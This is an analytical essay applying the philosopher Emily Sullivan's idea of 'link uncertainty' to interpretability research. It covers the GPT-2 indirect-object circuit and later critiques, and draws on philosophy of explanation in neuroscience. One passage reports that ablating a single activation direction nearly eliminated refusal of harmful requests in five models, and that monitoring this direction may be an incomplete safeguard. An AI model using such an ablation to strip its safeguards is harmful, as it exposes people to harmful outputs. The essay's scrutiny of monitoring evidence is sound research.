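# Link uncertainty in interpretability: does an analysis that reproduces a model's behaviour explain it?

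## What does an interpretability study show, and what does it claim to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the calculations inside a neural network to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Developers don't write these calculations by hand; they design a training process, and the network learns from data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that result. Researchers commonly pick one behaviour, find a small part of the network (or build a simplified copy) that reproduces it, and offer that as the explanation. Sometimes they also claim to have explained something wider, such as refusal or reasoning. An analysis, meaning a researcher's simplified account of a network, can clearly reproduce a behaviour, but it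 is harder to say whether it thereby explains anything.

### Networks, activations and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation that multiplies input numbers by other numbers (its weights), adds up the results, passes them through simple functions and repeats this over many layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher score means a more probable token. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, but the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output, change with the text.

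Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes their main components. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For example, at the last word of a prompt, a head can put most of its weight on an earlier name (it "attends to" the name) and copy information about that name forward. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at a single position. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components read, so a researcher can ask what any one of them contributed. Heads are convenient units for this, but they may not be the right ones. Sharkey and colleagues note that a single head can respond to several unrelated things.

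Looking at activations shows what information is present in the network, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers test that by changing activations and checking whether the output changes. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros, an average, or an activation from another prompt. In activation patching, a more targeted version, the researcher runs the network on one prompt but inserts, at one component, the activation recorded on a different prompt. If the two prompts differ only in which person is the giver, and the inserted activation switches the answer from one name to the other, then that component carries information about who is giving.

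A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say produces a behaviour. They run it by itself by ablating everything outside it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's vocabulary, describe circuits as sub-networks that closely replicate the full model's performance on a narrow task. Barez and colleagues define success more explicitly. Researchers specify the capability as a dataset of queries, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the network's performance on that dataset. This standard covers only outputs on chosen prompts, so the claim that a circuit produces the behaviour goes beyond it.

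### The 2022 circuit

One of the most studied circuits comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs a task they named indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated similar prompts from 15 templates, using first names from a list of 100. Across 100,000 prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits over all prompts.

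A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), remove any name that occurs more than once, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the network's heads, in seven groups, carry out these steps. They found the heads by working backwards from the output, patching one route between components at a time. "Name mover" heads, active at the end of the prompt, copy whichever name they attend to. "S-inhibition" heads steer the name movers away from John. The S-inhibition heads get their information from "duplicate token" heads, which are active at the second "John" and attend back to the first. Two other groups detect the repetition by another route. Of the remaining two groups, one pushes against the right name. The other has little effect until the name movers are ablated, and then replaces them so well that the lead drops by only 5%.

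The tests were unusually thorough for the time. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, substituting averages from prompts with three different names to preserve the sentence pattern but remove the repetition. The circuit kept 87% of the network's lead. They then tested whether the circuit and network still behaved alike when the same heads were removed from both, because a circuit can match the intact network while missing a redundant part. The two stayed close when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time, but a search for the most damaging sets found some that made them differ by up to 3.09 logits, most of the original effect. A cruder circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the correct answer, matched the intact network even more closely than the full circuit did, but random removals were enough to show that it was incomplete.

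Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the network finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name should cause errors. An extra sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while with an extra sentence about John it was 0.4%. This is better evidence than the match in outputs because these prompts were not used to find the circuit. They acknowledged gaps in their explanation. They did not analyse the MLPs, but the network could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were ablated.

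The GPT-2 small study is old, but it is still the best place to start, because so many people have returned to the same task that we can see which parts of the original account held up. GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022, and *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests claims about circuits in networks of up to 7.6 billion parameters.

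### Three statements and two links

A reader can come away from such a study believing any of three things:

- The circuit reproduces the network's outputs on these prompts.
- The network computes its answer in this way.
- This is how language models keep track of who is who.

Wang and colleagues measured how well their analysis reproduces the model's behaviour. A claim about how the network computes also requires a link to the network, meaning evidence that the analysis describes the computation the network actually performs. A claim about how language models keep track of who is who further requires a link to the phenomenon, meaning evidence that the behaviour measured on the test prompts represents the target phenomenon, which is what the study is meant to explain. The target may be much wider than the measured behaviour. Fifteen templates about two people and a gift are a small sample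 of the ways a text can require its reader to keep people apart.

This division is a way to organise the problem, not standard terminology, and others divide it differently. A recent sequence of forum posts on toy networks identifies two interpretations in the usual circuit study. Researchers first attribute the behaviour of the whole network to a circuit, then restate the circuit as an algorithm that a person can follow. Rival candidates can arise at each step. This scheme separates two errors that "the link to the network" groups together, because an analysis can pick the wrong components, or pick the right ones and misdescribe what they do. But the scheme only aims to explain the network itself on a specified set of inputs, so it has no separate place for the inference to language models in general. It is worth keeping both the forum posts' distinction between the two steps and this report's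 distinction between the network studied and language models in general.

### How the statements have fared

Even the claim that the 2022 circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's outputs holds mainly for prompts the model answers correctly. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) split the prompts by whether the model had chosen the right name. The circuit made the same choice on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there are two names to choose from, the circuit gave the correct answer on the rest of the model's errors. These figures are for ablation with averages. When the ablation used signals from other prompts, the circuit matched 91.2% of the correct choices and 40.6% of the errors. The model erred on only 884 of 100,000 prompts, so these mismatches barely affect the average scores.

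Most of the errors cannot be dismissed as noise that the circuit was never meant to explain. Zhang and colleagues restored 63 combinations of head and position that the circuit had left out, and on fresh prompts the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, with a loss of 0.41 percentage points on the correct answers. Some of the missing computation depended on the object in the sentence, which the three-step procedure does not include. When they gave the added heads information from the word "snack" in place of the original gift, the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The three-step procedure may be enough for someone who only wants to know how the network usually succeeds, but not for someone who wants to know when it will fail.

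*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) challenges the link between the algorithm and the network more directly. It uses prompts in which both names occur twice, adding a remark that Mary was happy between the trip to the shop and John's gift. The algorithm rules out both names and has none left to output, but GPT-2 small still favours the right name about 89% of the time. The earlier test with an extra Mary gives similar evidence. Errors rose to 23.4%, which shows that repetition matters to the network, but the network was still right about 77% of the time on prompts for which the algorithm has no answer.

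The isolated circuit even did better than the network on these prompts, with a lead of 2.72 logits against the network's 2.12. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test procedure. Ablating everything outside the circuit cuts the routes by which other words reach the duplicate-detecting heads, and leaves only the route from the second mention of the giver. The circuit therefore always suppresses the giver's name, which is the wrong answer. In the whole network, one of the key heads divides its attention between the two repeated names. So the circuit gives the right answer for a reason that does not hold in the network, and the algorithm describes neither the circuit nor the network on these prompts.

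The 2022 study's list of components held up better than its account of what those components do. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they recovered every head in the original circuit, and 92% of the connections were the same when both names occurred twice.

Wang and colleagues did not claim to have shown how all language models do the task. They compared their study to work on model organisms in biology and hoped to have described phenomena "likely to be found in broader circumstances". In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found that a small set of heads again drove the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

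He and colleagues have since run a sharper test. At the end of one prompt, they replaced the outputs of a few heads with those from a run on another prompt, and counted how many heads they had to replace before the answer followed the other prompt more than 90% of the time. The count was three for GPT-2 small and two for each of five networks with the same architecture, which differ from one another only in the random seed used to start training. All six do the task about equally well. Across ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, the count ranged from one to five. These counts depend on the threshold, but the underlying variation is large. In one of the ten runs, a single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts, and in another the best single head did so on 23.6%.

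*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It covers the same task in six networks from four families: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. In each network, the experimenters isolated a limited part of the activations, a "core", and reversed the network's choice of name by acting on it. So the networks may share something at a coarser level than individual heads, though how much is unclear. Removing the smallest cores at the repeated name alone brought GPT-2 small down to roughly chance, but the other five networks required removal at the end of the prompt as well. Being able to reverse the answer in all six networks is also not yet evidence that they all rule out repeated names.

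### Why the links matter

The same three statements come up when the behaviour is a safeguard, where more is at stake than in the drink example. A study by He and colleagues examined refusal in five instruction-tuned models, which refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. After the experimenters removed one direction, a particular pattern across the activations, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 such requests. This measured result is strong, but it doesn't establish that the direction is how the models refuse. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which steers refusal may not be the only representation of it, or a complete one. The experiment also may not cover everything people mean by refusal. It counted a reply as a refusal if a refusal phrase appeared in the first 12 tokens, but a model could open with an apology and then help anyway.

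A company that wants to monitor that direction and release the model based on the readings has to know whether the model can refuse, or fail to refuse, through some other mechanism, and whether the opening phrase reliably predicts what the model goes on to do. The philosopher Emily Sullivan's term for this kind of gap is link uncertainty, a lack of empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to explain. She coined it for machine-learning models that scientists use to study the world, so applying it to analyses of the networks themselves is an extension. Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic evidence is most needed for purposes such as verifying that a capability is absent and giving guarantees beyond the tested inputs. For those purposes, a match on the tested inputs is not enough, because ordinary testing already shows how the model behaves there.

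## What is link uncertainty, and is it the real obstacle to understanding?

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that scientists who use machine learning to study something else, such as disease, need not give up understanding in return for better predictions. Philosophers of science have commonly held that simple models give more understanding than complex ones, partly because a person can see how a simple model works. Yet more and more scientists use large neural networks that even their developers cannot follow. Sullivan argues that scientists can still learn about a phenomenon from such a network if they have good evidence connecting the network to the phenomenon. On this view, the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of this evidence, which Sullivan calls link uncertainty.

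In this argument, the network is the model and some part of the world is the target. For example, a disease predictor models how diseases develop. In interpretability research, the network itself is the target, which changes the argument.

### Schelling's checkerboard

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether racial segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. He put two types of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours were of its own type, he moved it to the nearest empty square, and he repeated this until no coin had to move. The rule lets a coin stay in a local minority, for example with three neighbours of its own type and five of the other, but the board still ends up segregated.

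Sullivan separates three questions about this model. The first is how the simulation works, which the rule fully explains. The second is how preferences alone could segregate a city. Answering it requires saying what the pieces stand for: the coins are people of different races, the empty squares are vacant houses, and the rule is a preference about neighbours. The result is a how-possibly explanation, an account of what could produce segregation. The third question is why real cities are segregated, and answering it requires evidence that such preferences actually drive people's moves.

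When Schelling introduced the model, nobody had evidence that residential preferences cause segregation in real cities, so in Sullivan's view the model did not explain segregation in any of them. The geographer William Clark later tested it against data on residential preferences, in studies published in 1991 and 1992. Sullivan describes the result as limited evidence that preferences are an actual cause. If research had instead traced all segregation to institutional racism, the model would still have produced the same pattern, but it would have explained nothing about real cities.

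The new understanding came from Clark's studies, which provided evidence from outside Schelling's model. The model had not changed since its publication, and researchers did not need to learn anything more about how it worked. It remained useful after the studies because it shows why a population with these preferences is likely to become segregated, which a survey of preferences would not show by itself.

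### Two ways to compute a factorial

Sullivan then argues that gaps in our knowledge of a model's workings are often harmless. Her example is the factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a given number. A recursive program treats the factorial of 7 as 7 times the factorial of 6, the factorial of 6 as 6 times the factorial of 5, and so on down to 1, and then does the multiplications. An iterative program keeps a running product as it counts: 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5,040. Both programs return 5,040, but they store different things along the way. A programmer who needs to check the calculation halfway through should choose the iterative one.

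A climate scientist whose model uses factorials can explain a climate pattern just as well without knowing which program the computer runs to calculate them. Sullivan calls this an implementation black box, because the scientist knows what a step achieves but not how the computer carries it out. Schelling's model contains black boxes too, since we can see why the board becomes segregated without following the path of any particular coin.

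Sullivan does think we need some knowledge of a model's general procedure. If all we knew about Schelling's model was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, we could hardly use it to explain anything. She thinks we usually know enough about neural networks, because developers know how they trained the network and can check roughly what it responds to. For example, they can use a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the network's classification. This can reveal that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

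### Three opaque networks

To show that the link matters more than opacity, Sullivan compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

The first network classifies photographs of skin as melanoma or healthy moles, and its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, and they use appearance to decide when to take a biopsy. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help doctors and patients understand why a particular mole needs attention. Its developers trained it mainly on photographs of white skin, so this understanding does not extend to other skin tones.

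Deep Patient, developed by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, predicts disease from medical records. They trained it on more than 700,000 patients and tested how well it predicted 78 medical problems in 76,214 of them, reporting a 15% improvement in accuracy. "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work," said Joel Dudley, one of the developers. Sullivan is concerned instead with whether the network explains disease. It had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the tests is weak evidence of illness. This suggests that the network partly relies on doctors' decisions to order tests. Deep Patient shows that one system can predict many diseases from past records, and it gives researchers hypotheses to investigate, but it does not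 explain why a patient falls ill.

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski built the third network, which infers sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They used pictures of white Americans from dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, the network correctly distinguished them 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that hormone exposure before birth influences both sexual orientation and facial features. Sullivan considers this link by far the weakest of the three. Many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which prenatal hormones do not explain. Openly gay people on dating websites may not represent gay people in general, and much of the existing research counts against the theory. So the network, though very accurate, gives almost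 no understanding of what its developers wanted to explain.

### What the comparison supports

If the three networks are equally opaque but give different amounts of understanding, something other than opacity must account for the difference. The comparison also shows that accuracy is not enough for understanding, since the face network was accurate too. But it does not show that opacity matters little, because Sullivan does not compare networks with equally good links and different degrees of opacity. The factorial programs come closest, but we know in advance that their hidden difference cannot affect the answer. With a trained neural network, we usually don't know which hidden details matter.

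Link uncertainty is also hard to separate from opacity. We know the face network picked up on grooming because its developers examined which features it was using. If they had been unable to look, the 91% would have seemed much better evidence for the hormone theory. The same is true of the snow behind the wolves. Looking inside a network, even roughly, is one way to find out whether it is connected to the right thing, so greater opacity tends to leave more link uncertainty.

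The cases also involve different questions, which accounts for part of the gap in understanding. Sullivan credits the melanoma network with helping to explain why a doctor should biopsy a mole. She faults the other two for failing to explain what causes a disease or a sexual orientation, which is much harder. The melanoma network would do no better than Deep Patient at explaining why moles become cancerous.

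Sullivan considers a related worry, that the outside evidence may provide the whole explanation. She answers that the model still has a role after researchers have established the link. This is more convincing for Schelling's model, which derives a surprising result from mild preferences, than for the melanoma network, because most of what a doctor understands about biopsies comes from dermatology that predates the network.

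This leaves a claim that is weaker than Sullivan's but still important. Without evidence for the link, neither the model's accuracy nor a full account of how it works will explain the target. How much of the model we must understand to get that evidence varies from case to case.

### Which details matter, and to whom?

Michael Tamir and Elay Shech pressed Sullivan on this point in a 2022 chapter, *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*. They agree that opacity is often harmless, but they distinguish between kinds of hidden detail. Whether a map-maker uses red or blue ink makes no difference to a map. But they argue that we can't dismiss details like which stations a subway map connects as mere implementation, even if such details sometimes turn out not to matter.

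In her reply, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan rejects any fixed division between relevant and irrelevant details. Whether a detail is relevant depends on what we are trying to understand. The programming language behind a climate model is irrelevant to understanding the climate. But some languages protect against failures that others allow, so the language may matter a great deal to someone studying how a system behaves in use. For Sullivan, the question is always which facts about a model we need to reduce link uncertainty for a given target. This is a sensible position, and by taking it she concedes that we sometimes need to look inside the model.

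Tamir and Shech also divide link uncertainty in two. The data and the model may misrepresent the target, or there may be too little empirical evidence connecting the model to it. Sullivan largely welcomes this and illustrates it with a network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The network was highly accurate, and it classified patients with asthma as low risk. They were at low risk because of the treatment hospitals were already giving them. The pattern was real, and more data from the same hospitals would only have confirmed it. But the researchers also wanted help in planning treatment, and for that purpose the network was dangerously misleading, because someone who followed it might withhold the care that kept these patients alive.

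The two sides disagree most about what such networks are for. Tamir and Shech propose that the target is the relationships between features represented in the data, and that we should not expect to learn from the network why a feature is predictive. Sullivan accepts this for some uses but thinks it leaves out scientists' usual aim of understanding the world. In her account, scientists can get a possible explanation from a network but need other research to support it. The practical difference is small, since both sides agree that the network cannot establish a cause by itself.

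### Is the missing piece a link or a mechanism?

A more fundamental objection concerns the comparison with Schelling. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, argues that machine-learning models used in science work as highly idealised toy models. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks this overstates their role in explanation and leads us to expect too much of them. Jensen compares them instead to phenomenological models, which describe a pattern in the data but not what produces it. For example, a tide table worked out from years of measurements at a harbour can be very accurate without any reference to the moon. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, make a similar comparison, but use it to argue that building such models depends little on the theories of the field that uses them.

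According to Jensen, these models already have an empirical basis, but we don't know the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies they identify. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty".

This fits Deep Patient better than Sullivan's account does. Schelling proposed a mechanism without having data, and Clark could then test it. The Mount Sinai researchers had data on hundreds of thousands of patients but no mechanism, so somebody first has to propose one. Better predictions may not help much with finding it. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, a 2026 position paper, argues that in the complex settings where machine learning does well, many incompatible mechanisms would produce essentially the same patterns in the data. If so, a network can predict those patterns very well without giving us any reason to prefer one mechanism to another.

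Still, mechanism uncertainty doesn't describe everything that goes wrong in these cases. The pattern the melanoma network relies on may not hold for darker skin, and a pattern found in pictures from dating websites may not hold for all gay people. Even if we knew what produced the pattern in the sample, we might not know whether it extends to the target. "Link uncertainty" is the better name for that problem.

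Sullivan and Jensen also disagree less than their terms suggest. In replying to Tamir and Shech, Sullivan already says that these networks provide no causal support of their own and only point to hypotheses for further research. Sullivan and Jensen still differ on whether pointing to hypotheses is enough to count as a how-possibly explanation. Jensen is more sceptical, which seems right for Deep Patient, because "something in these records predicts schizophrenia" does not yet describe a possible cause.

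### When the network is the target

Sullivan's argument is about using models to explain the world. Sullivan explicitly separates this from explaining how a model works, which is the task interpretability researchers take on, and says that their task does not require knowing how the model relates to the world. In the factorial example, the climate scientist can ignore whether the program is recursive or iterative. An interpretability researcher wants to know which one is running, and the answer 5,040 doesn't help because both programs produce it. Sullivan's claim that we can often do without the implementation therefore doesn't apply to interpretability, where the implementation is what we want to understand.

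To apply the idea of link uncertainty here, we have to treat the network as the target and the researcher's analysis as the model. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, does much the same for explainable AI, a field that builds tools to account for the decisions of machine-learning systems. She distinguishes a "Model-World" question, about how a network simplifies the world, from a "Model-Model" question, about how an explanation simplifies a network. One of her examples is LIME, a tool that models a network by fitting a simple formula to its decisions around a single case, such as a rejected loan application.

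Sullivan does not object to the simplification. The map of the London Underground distorts the real layout of the tunnels, and the ideal gas law ignores the forces between particles, yet both are useful because the distortions do not affect what their users need to know. The difficulty is in checking that this is also true of an explanation of a network. She considers several rules:

- The "map" rule requires the explanation to give the same output as the network for every input.
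- The "elimination" rule requires the network's decision to stay the same when we remove the input features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- A weaker version of either rule asks only that it hold with a high enough probability.

The best tool in one comparison that Sullivan cites agreed with the network about 85% of the time, so it failed the map rule. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show the reasons for a decision, which people usually want, because a second model could reach the same decisions for other reasons. Elimination comes closer to showing those reasons because it tests the claim about what matters. It resembles ablating everything outside a circuit, but is applied to the input.

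*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) represents a natural phenomenon as a function *f*. The network learns an approximation to it, *h\**, and an explanation tool produces a simpler approximation to the network, *p\**. We can then ask how well *p\** matches *h\**, and how well *h\** matches *f*. Oh argues that critics have concentrated on whether the explanation matches the network, when scientists care more about what they can learn from it about the phenomenon. An imperfect explanation can be valuable if it suggests hypotheses that scientists go on to test. That is reasonable for a biologist, who can test the hypothesis in the laboratory without relying on the network. But someone who has to decide whether the network itself is safe needs an explanation that describes the network correctly.

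Oh discusses link uncertainty in Sullivan's original sense and sets aside generative models such as language models, which do not fit the scheme neatly. In the 2022 study of GPT-2 small, *h\** would be the network and *p\** the three-step procedure for finding the right name, but it is less obvious what *f* would be. The study's wider claim was about language models, not English sentences, so the phenomenon is a wider range of networks and text, and GPT-2 small is a sample of it. The link to the phenomenon then depends mostly on whether the sample is representative.

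No published work appears to apply the term "link uncertainty" to circuits or other analyses of a network's internals. Sullivan comes closest in her reply to Tamir and Shech, where she allows that the target of understanding may be the model itself. In the example about programming languages, she describes link uncertainty between the language, the model and the situation in which people use it. Extending the term to a network's internals is therefore compatible with how she thinks about targets, but it needs its own argument.

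### What full access changes

The biggest difference is in the experiments researchers can do. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that we can measure, replicate and manipulate the internal operations of a language model far more completely than those of a brain. They describe an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers had found an internal pattern that became active at mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed the pattern's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Clark could not change the preferences of a city's residents in this way to see who moved. The experiment shows what the pattern can do at an abnormal strength, but we need other evidence to know what it does in an ordinary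 conversation.

Link uncertainty remains even when researchers can read every weight in a model. The weights are the mechanism, but nobody can understand a network by reading millions or billions of numbers. An analysis is useful because it leaves nearly all of them out, and whoever offers it is claiming that the omitted parts don't matter for the question at hand. That claim can be false. Researchers had full access to GPT-2 small, and the three-step procedure still failed to describe it on prompts that repeated both names.

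Access may also change what counts as evidence. Sullivan notes that explanations of mathematical dependencies may need something other than empirical support, but leaves the matter for future work. A trained network is a fixed calculation, so for a very small one it might be possible to prove that a proposed algorithm gives the same output for every input. The proof would also have to cover the intermediate steps, because the recursive and iterative programs produce the same factorials through different steps.

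This assumes that there is a fact about which procedure a network follows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a similar view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is therefore a well-defined question. If they are right, the link between an explanation and the network holds to some definite degree, whether or not anyone has a test good enough to measure it. Otherwise, several analyses might be equally good, and it would be a mistake to ask for the correct one.

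Jensen's distinction also applies here. An analysis fitted only to a network's inputs and outputs is like the tide table: it may predict well, but it gives no information about the mechanism. Researchers can learn more from ablation and patching because these methods intervene on the mechanism. So for a single network, mechanism uncertainty and a missing link to the network are nearly the same, and researchers are in a much better position to reduce this uncertainty than Schelling or the Mount Sinai team were.

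Access helps much less with the link to the phenomenon. We could have a complete account of one training run of Pythia-160m and still not know how the other nine do the same task, since the runs differ in how many heads carry the answer. Access also doesn't settle whether a study has measured the right thing. Researchers could trace exactly how a model produces the opening phrases counted in the refusal experiment but, as in the case of the asthma patients, the pattern could be real and still mislead anyone who relied on it for safety.

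## Is reproducing a behaviour ever enough to explain it?

Philosophers of neuroscience were debating whether reproducing a behaviour is enough to explain it long before anyone tried to interpret language models. Neuroscientists often have an equation or a simulation that matches what a nerve cell or a person does, and they need to know whether it explains that behaviour. Mechanists hold that it does so only if it describes the parts that produce the behaviour. Their critics think a more abstract description can be enough. Interpretability researchers now have the same disagreement, and some of them propose to judge an analysis by its usefulness instead.

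### Saving the phenomena

The mechanist Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), gives an account of modelling that would fit most circuit studies. He treats a feature of a system as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and a model of that feature as any procedure whose own mapping is similar enough for the modeller's purposes. The model can be an equation, a program or a physical device, and it can be very accurate without explaining anything. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted where the planets would appear in the night sky using an elaborate system of circles moving on other circles, but nobody believes that these circles explain why the planets move. A slide rule multiplies numbers using logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way.

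Craver's main example is harder to dismiss. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. The pulse arises when the cell's membrane briefly lets sodium and potassium ions through. For sodium, the model gives

sodium current = *G* × *m*³*h* × (*V* − *V*₀)

where *G* is the most that the membrane can conduct, *V* is the voltage across it, and *V*₀ is the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing. The factor *m*³*h* gives the share of the maximum conductance available at each moment. Hodgkin and Huxley had a tentative picture of what it might stand for. Suppose that three particles in the membrane must all move into place before sodium can pass, and that a fourth can block the way. If *m* is the probability that any one of the three is in place, and *h* is the probability that the fourth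 is not blocking, then *m*³*h* is the probability that the way is open.

Hodgkin and Huxley's full equation reproduced the form, size and speed of the nerve pulse and several subtler effects. Yet they wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. They had used two variables for sodium because two were easier to fit to the curves than one. They thought that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally well.

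The equations summarised old data and also predicted how the current would change in new experiments. Craver grants that they explain a lot when combined with what physiologists already knew about membranes and ions. But they did not explain why the membrane's conductance changes when it does. So a model can explain some aspects of a phenomenon and merely describe others, and we can't tell which are which from its overall accuracy.

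### From how-possibly to how-actually

Craver places models on a scale from how-possibly to how-actually. A how-possibly model, such as Schelling's checkerboard, describes conjectured parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, but its proposer may have no idea whether those parts exist. A how-actually model describes the real parts and what they do. How-plausibly models fall in between and fit what researchers know about the parts to varying degrees.

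Hodgkin and Huxley's particles belonged at the how-possibly end. Over the following decades, Bertil Hille and others proposed that ions pass through pores with gates, and ruled out one candidate mechanism after another by experiment. Biochemists then isolated the channel proteins and learned how they change shape to let ions through. Craver thinks no one could explain the action potential until then. Some features of the 1952 equations turned out to match features of the channels, which Craver attributes to luck.

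Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that the scale from how-possibly to how-actually models measures evidence. Any how-possibly model might happen to be accurate, so accuracy can't distinguish it from a how-actually one. A model moves along the scale as researchers find evidence for it and against its rivals, even if the model itself doesn't change. This reading fits link uncertainty well. A circuit checked with a single score might describe the network perfectly, but nobody would yet have good reason to say so.

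Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the mechanist view into a requirement. A model explains a phenomenon only if there is a plausible mapping between the model and the mechanism behind the phenomenon. The mapping has to cover two things:

- The model's variables must correspond to identifiable components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism.
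- The dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations between the components.

The variables in the three-step procedure for finding the right name match GPT-2 small fairly well. One of them represents whether a name has occurred before, and the 2022 study found heads that detect repetition. The dependencies match less well. In the procedure, detecting a repeated name leads to its removal. But when both names occur twice, the network still favours the right one, so detection can't have that effect in the network. Applying the requirement this way shows where an analysis goes wrong, which a score for matching outputs does not.

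Craver argues that explanation matters even to someone who only wants good predictions, because explanations let us say what would happen if conditions were different and so give us more control. He illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. When Povinelli put a small trap in the bottom of the tube, only three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick at the correct end. Those three seem to have relied on a crude rule, always using the end furthest from the peanut. The rule worked, but it gave them no way to recognise when the trap no longer mattered. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was at the top and could catch nothing, they carried on as before.

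For the same reason, Craver wants an explanation to cover the conditions in which a phenomenon does not occur. The poison tetrodotoxin prevents action potentials by blocking the flow of sodium, and someone who understands the mechanism should be able to say why blocking sodium stops them. The 2022 circuit does not meet this standard, because it reproduced nearly all of the network's right answers but few of its errors.

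### Explaining without naming the parts

The mapping requirement would rule out a good deal of respected science. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, defends explanations that identify the mathematical function a system computes. In one of her examples, people can hold their gaze at an arbitrary position for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must store the eye's position. Sebastian Seung proposed that a network in the brainstem receives short pulses representing the eye's velocity and keeps a running total, adding for movement in one direction and subtracting for the other. Adding up velocity over time gives position, so the network performs mathematical integration.

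Egan argues that we learn something important when we recognise the network as an integrator, even if the model's variables don't correspond to particular parts of the network. We can see why varied inputs and outputs belong together, and predict the outputs for untried inputs. But she doesn't think the function is enough by itself. According to David Marr's theory of vision, the eye and brain calculate how sharply light intensity changes across an image. This helps an animal to see only because, in our world, sharp changes tend to mark real boundaries, such as changes in depth or surface. An explanation also has to include that fact about the environment.

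This is the best case for saying that reproducing a behaviour can explain it, because calling something an integrator is mainly a claim about its inputs and outputs. But the explanation is limited. Knowing that a program computes factorials tells us why it correctly gives 5,040 as the number of ways to arrange seven books on a shelf, but not whether it is recursive or iterative. The function must also match the system's behaviour across the whole range of inputs we care about, and "output the name that occurs only once" does not do this for GPT-2 small.

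Weiskopf defends a different kind of abstraction, in which a psychologist divides a person's ability into simpler abilities of the same person. A child's ability to do long division, for example, might be divided into abilities such as copying numbers, multiplying and adding. The analysis names no parts of the brain, but it can still be wrong, and researchers can look for separate evidence that the child has each simpler ability. A functional analysis can therefore progress from a how-possibly to a how-actually explanation without being mapped onto anatomy. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* (2014) adds that a functional unit can be spread across the brain, as long as its elements interact strongly enough, and that a psychological model can be complete without anyone mapping it onto a neural one.

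Interpretability researchers have usually looked for explanations in terms of particular attention heads. Networks that differ only in their random seed can spread the same task over different numbers of heads, so an account that holds for all of them may have to be more abstract. But a more abstract account still needs evidence about what happens inside the network. A child who can multiply may still have memorised the answer to a particular division problem. Likewise, showing that a network can detect repeated names doesn't show that it uses this ability to choose its answer.

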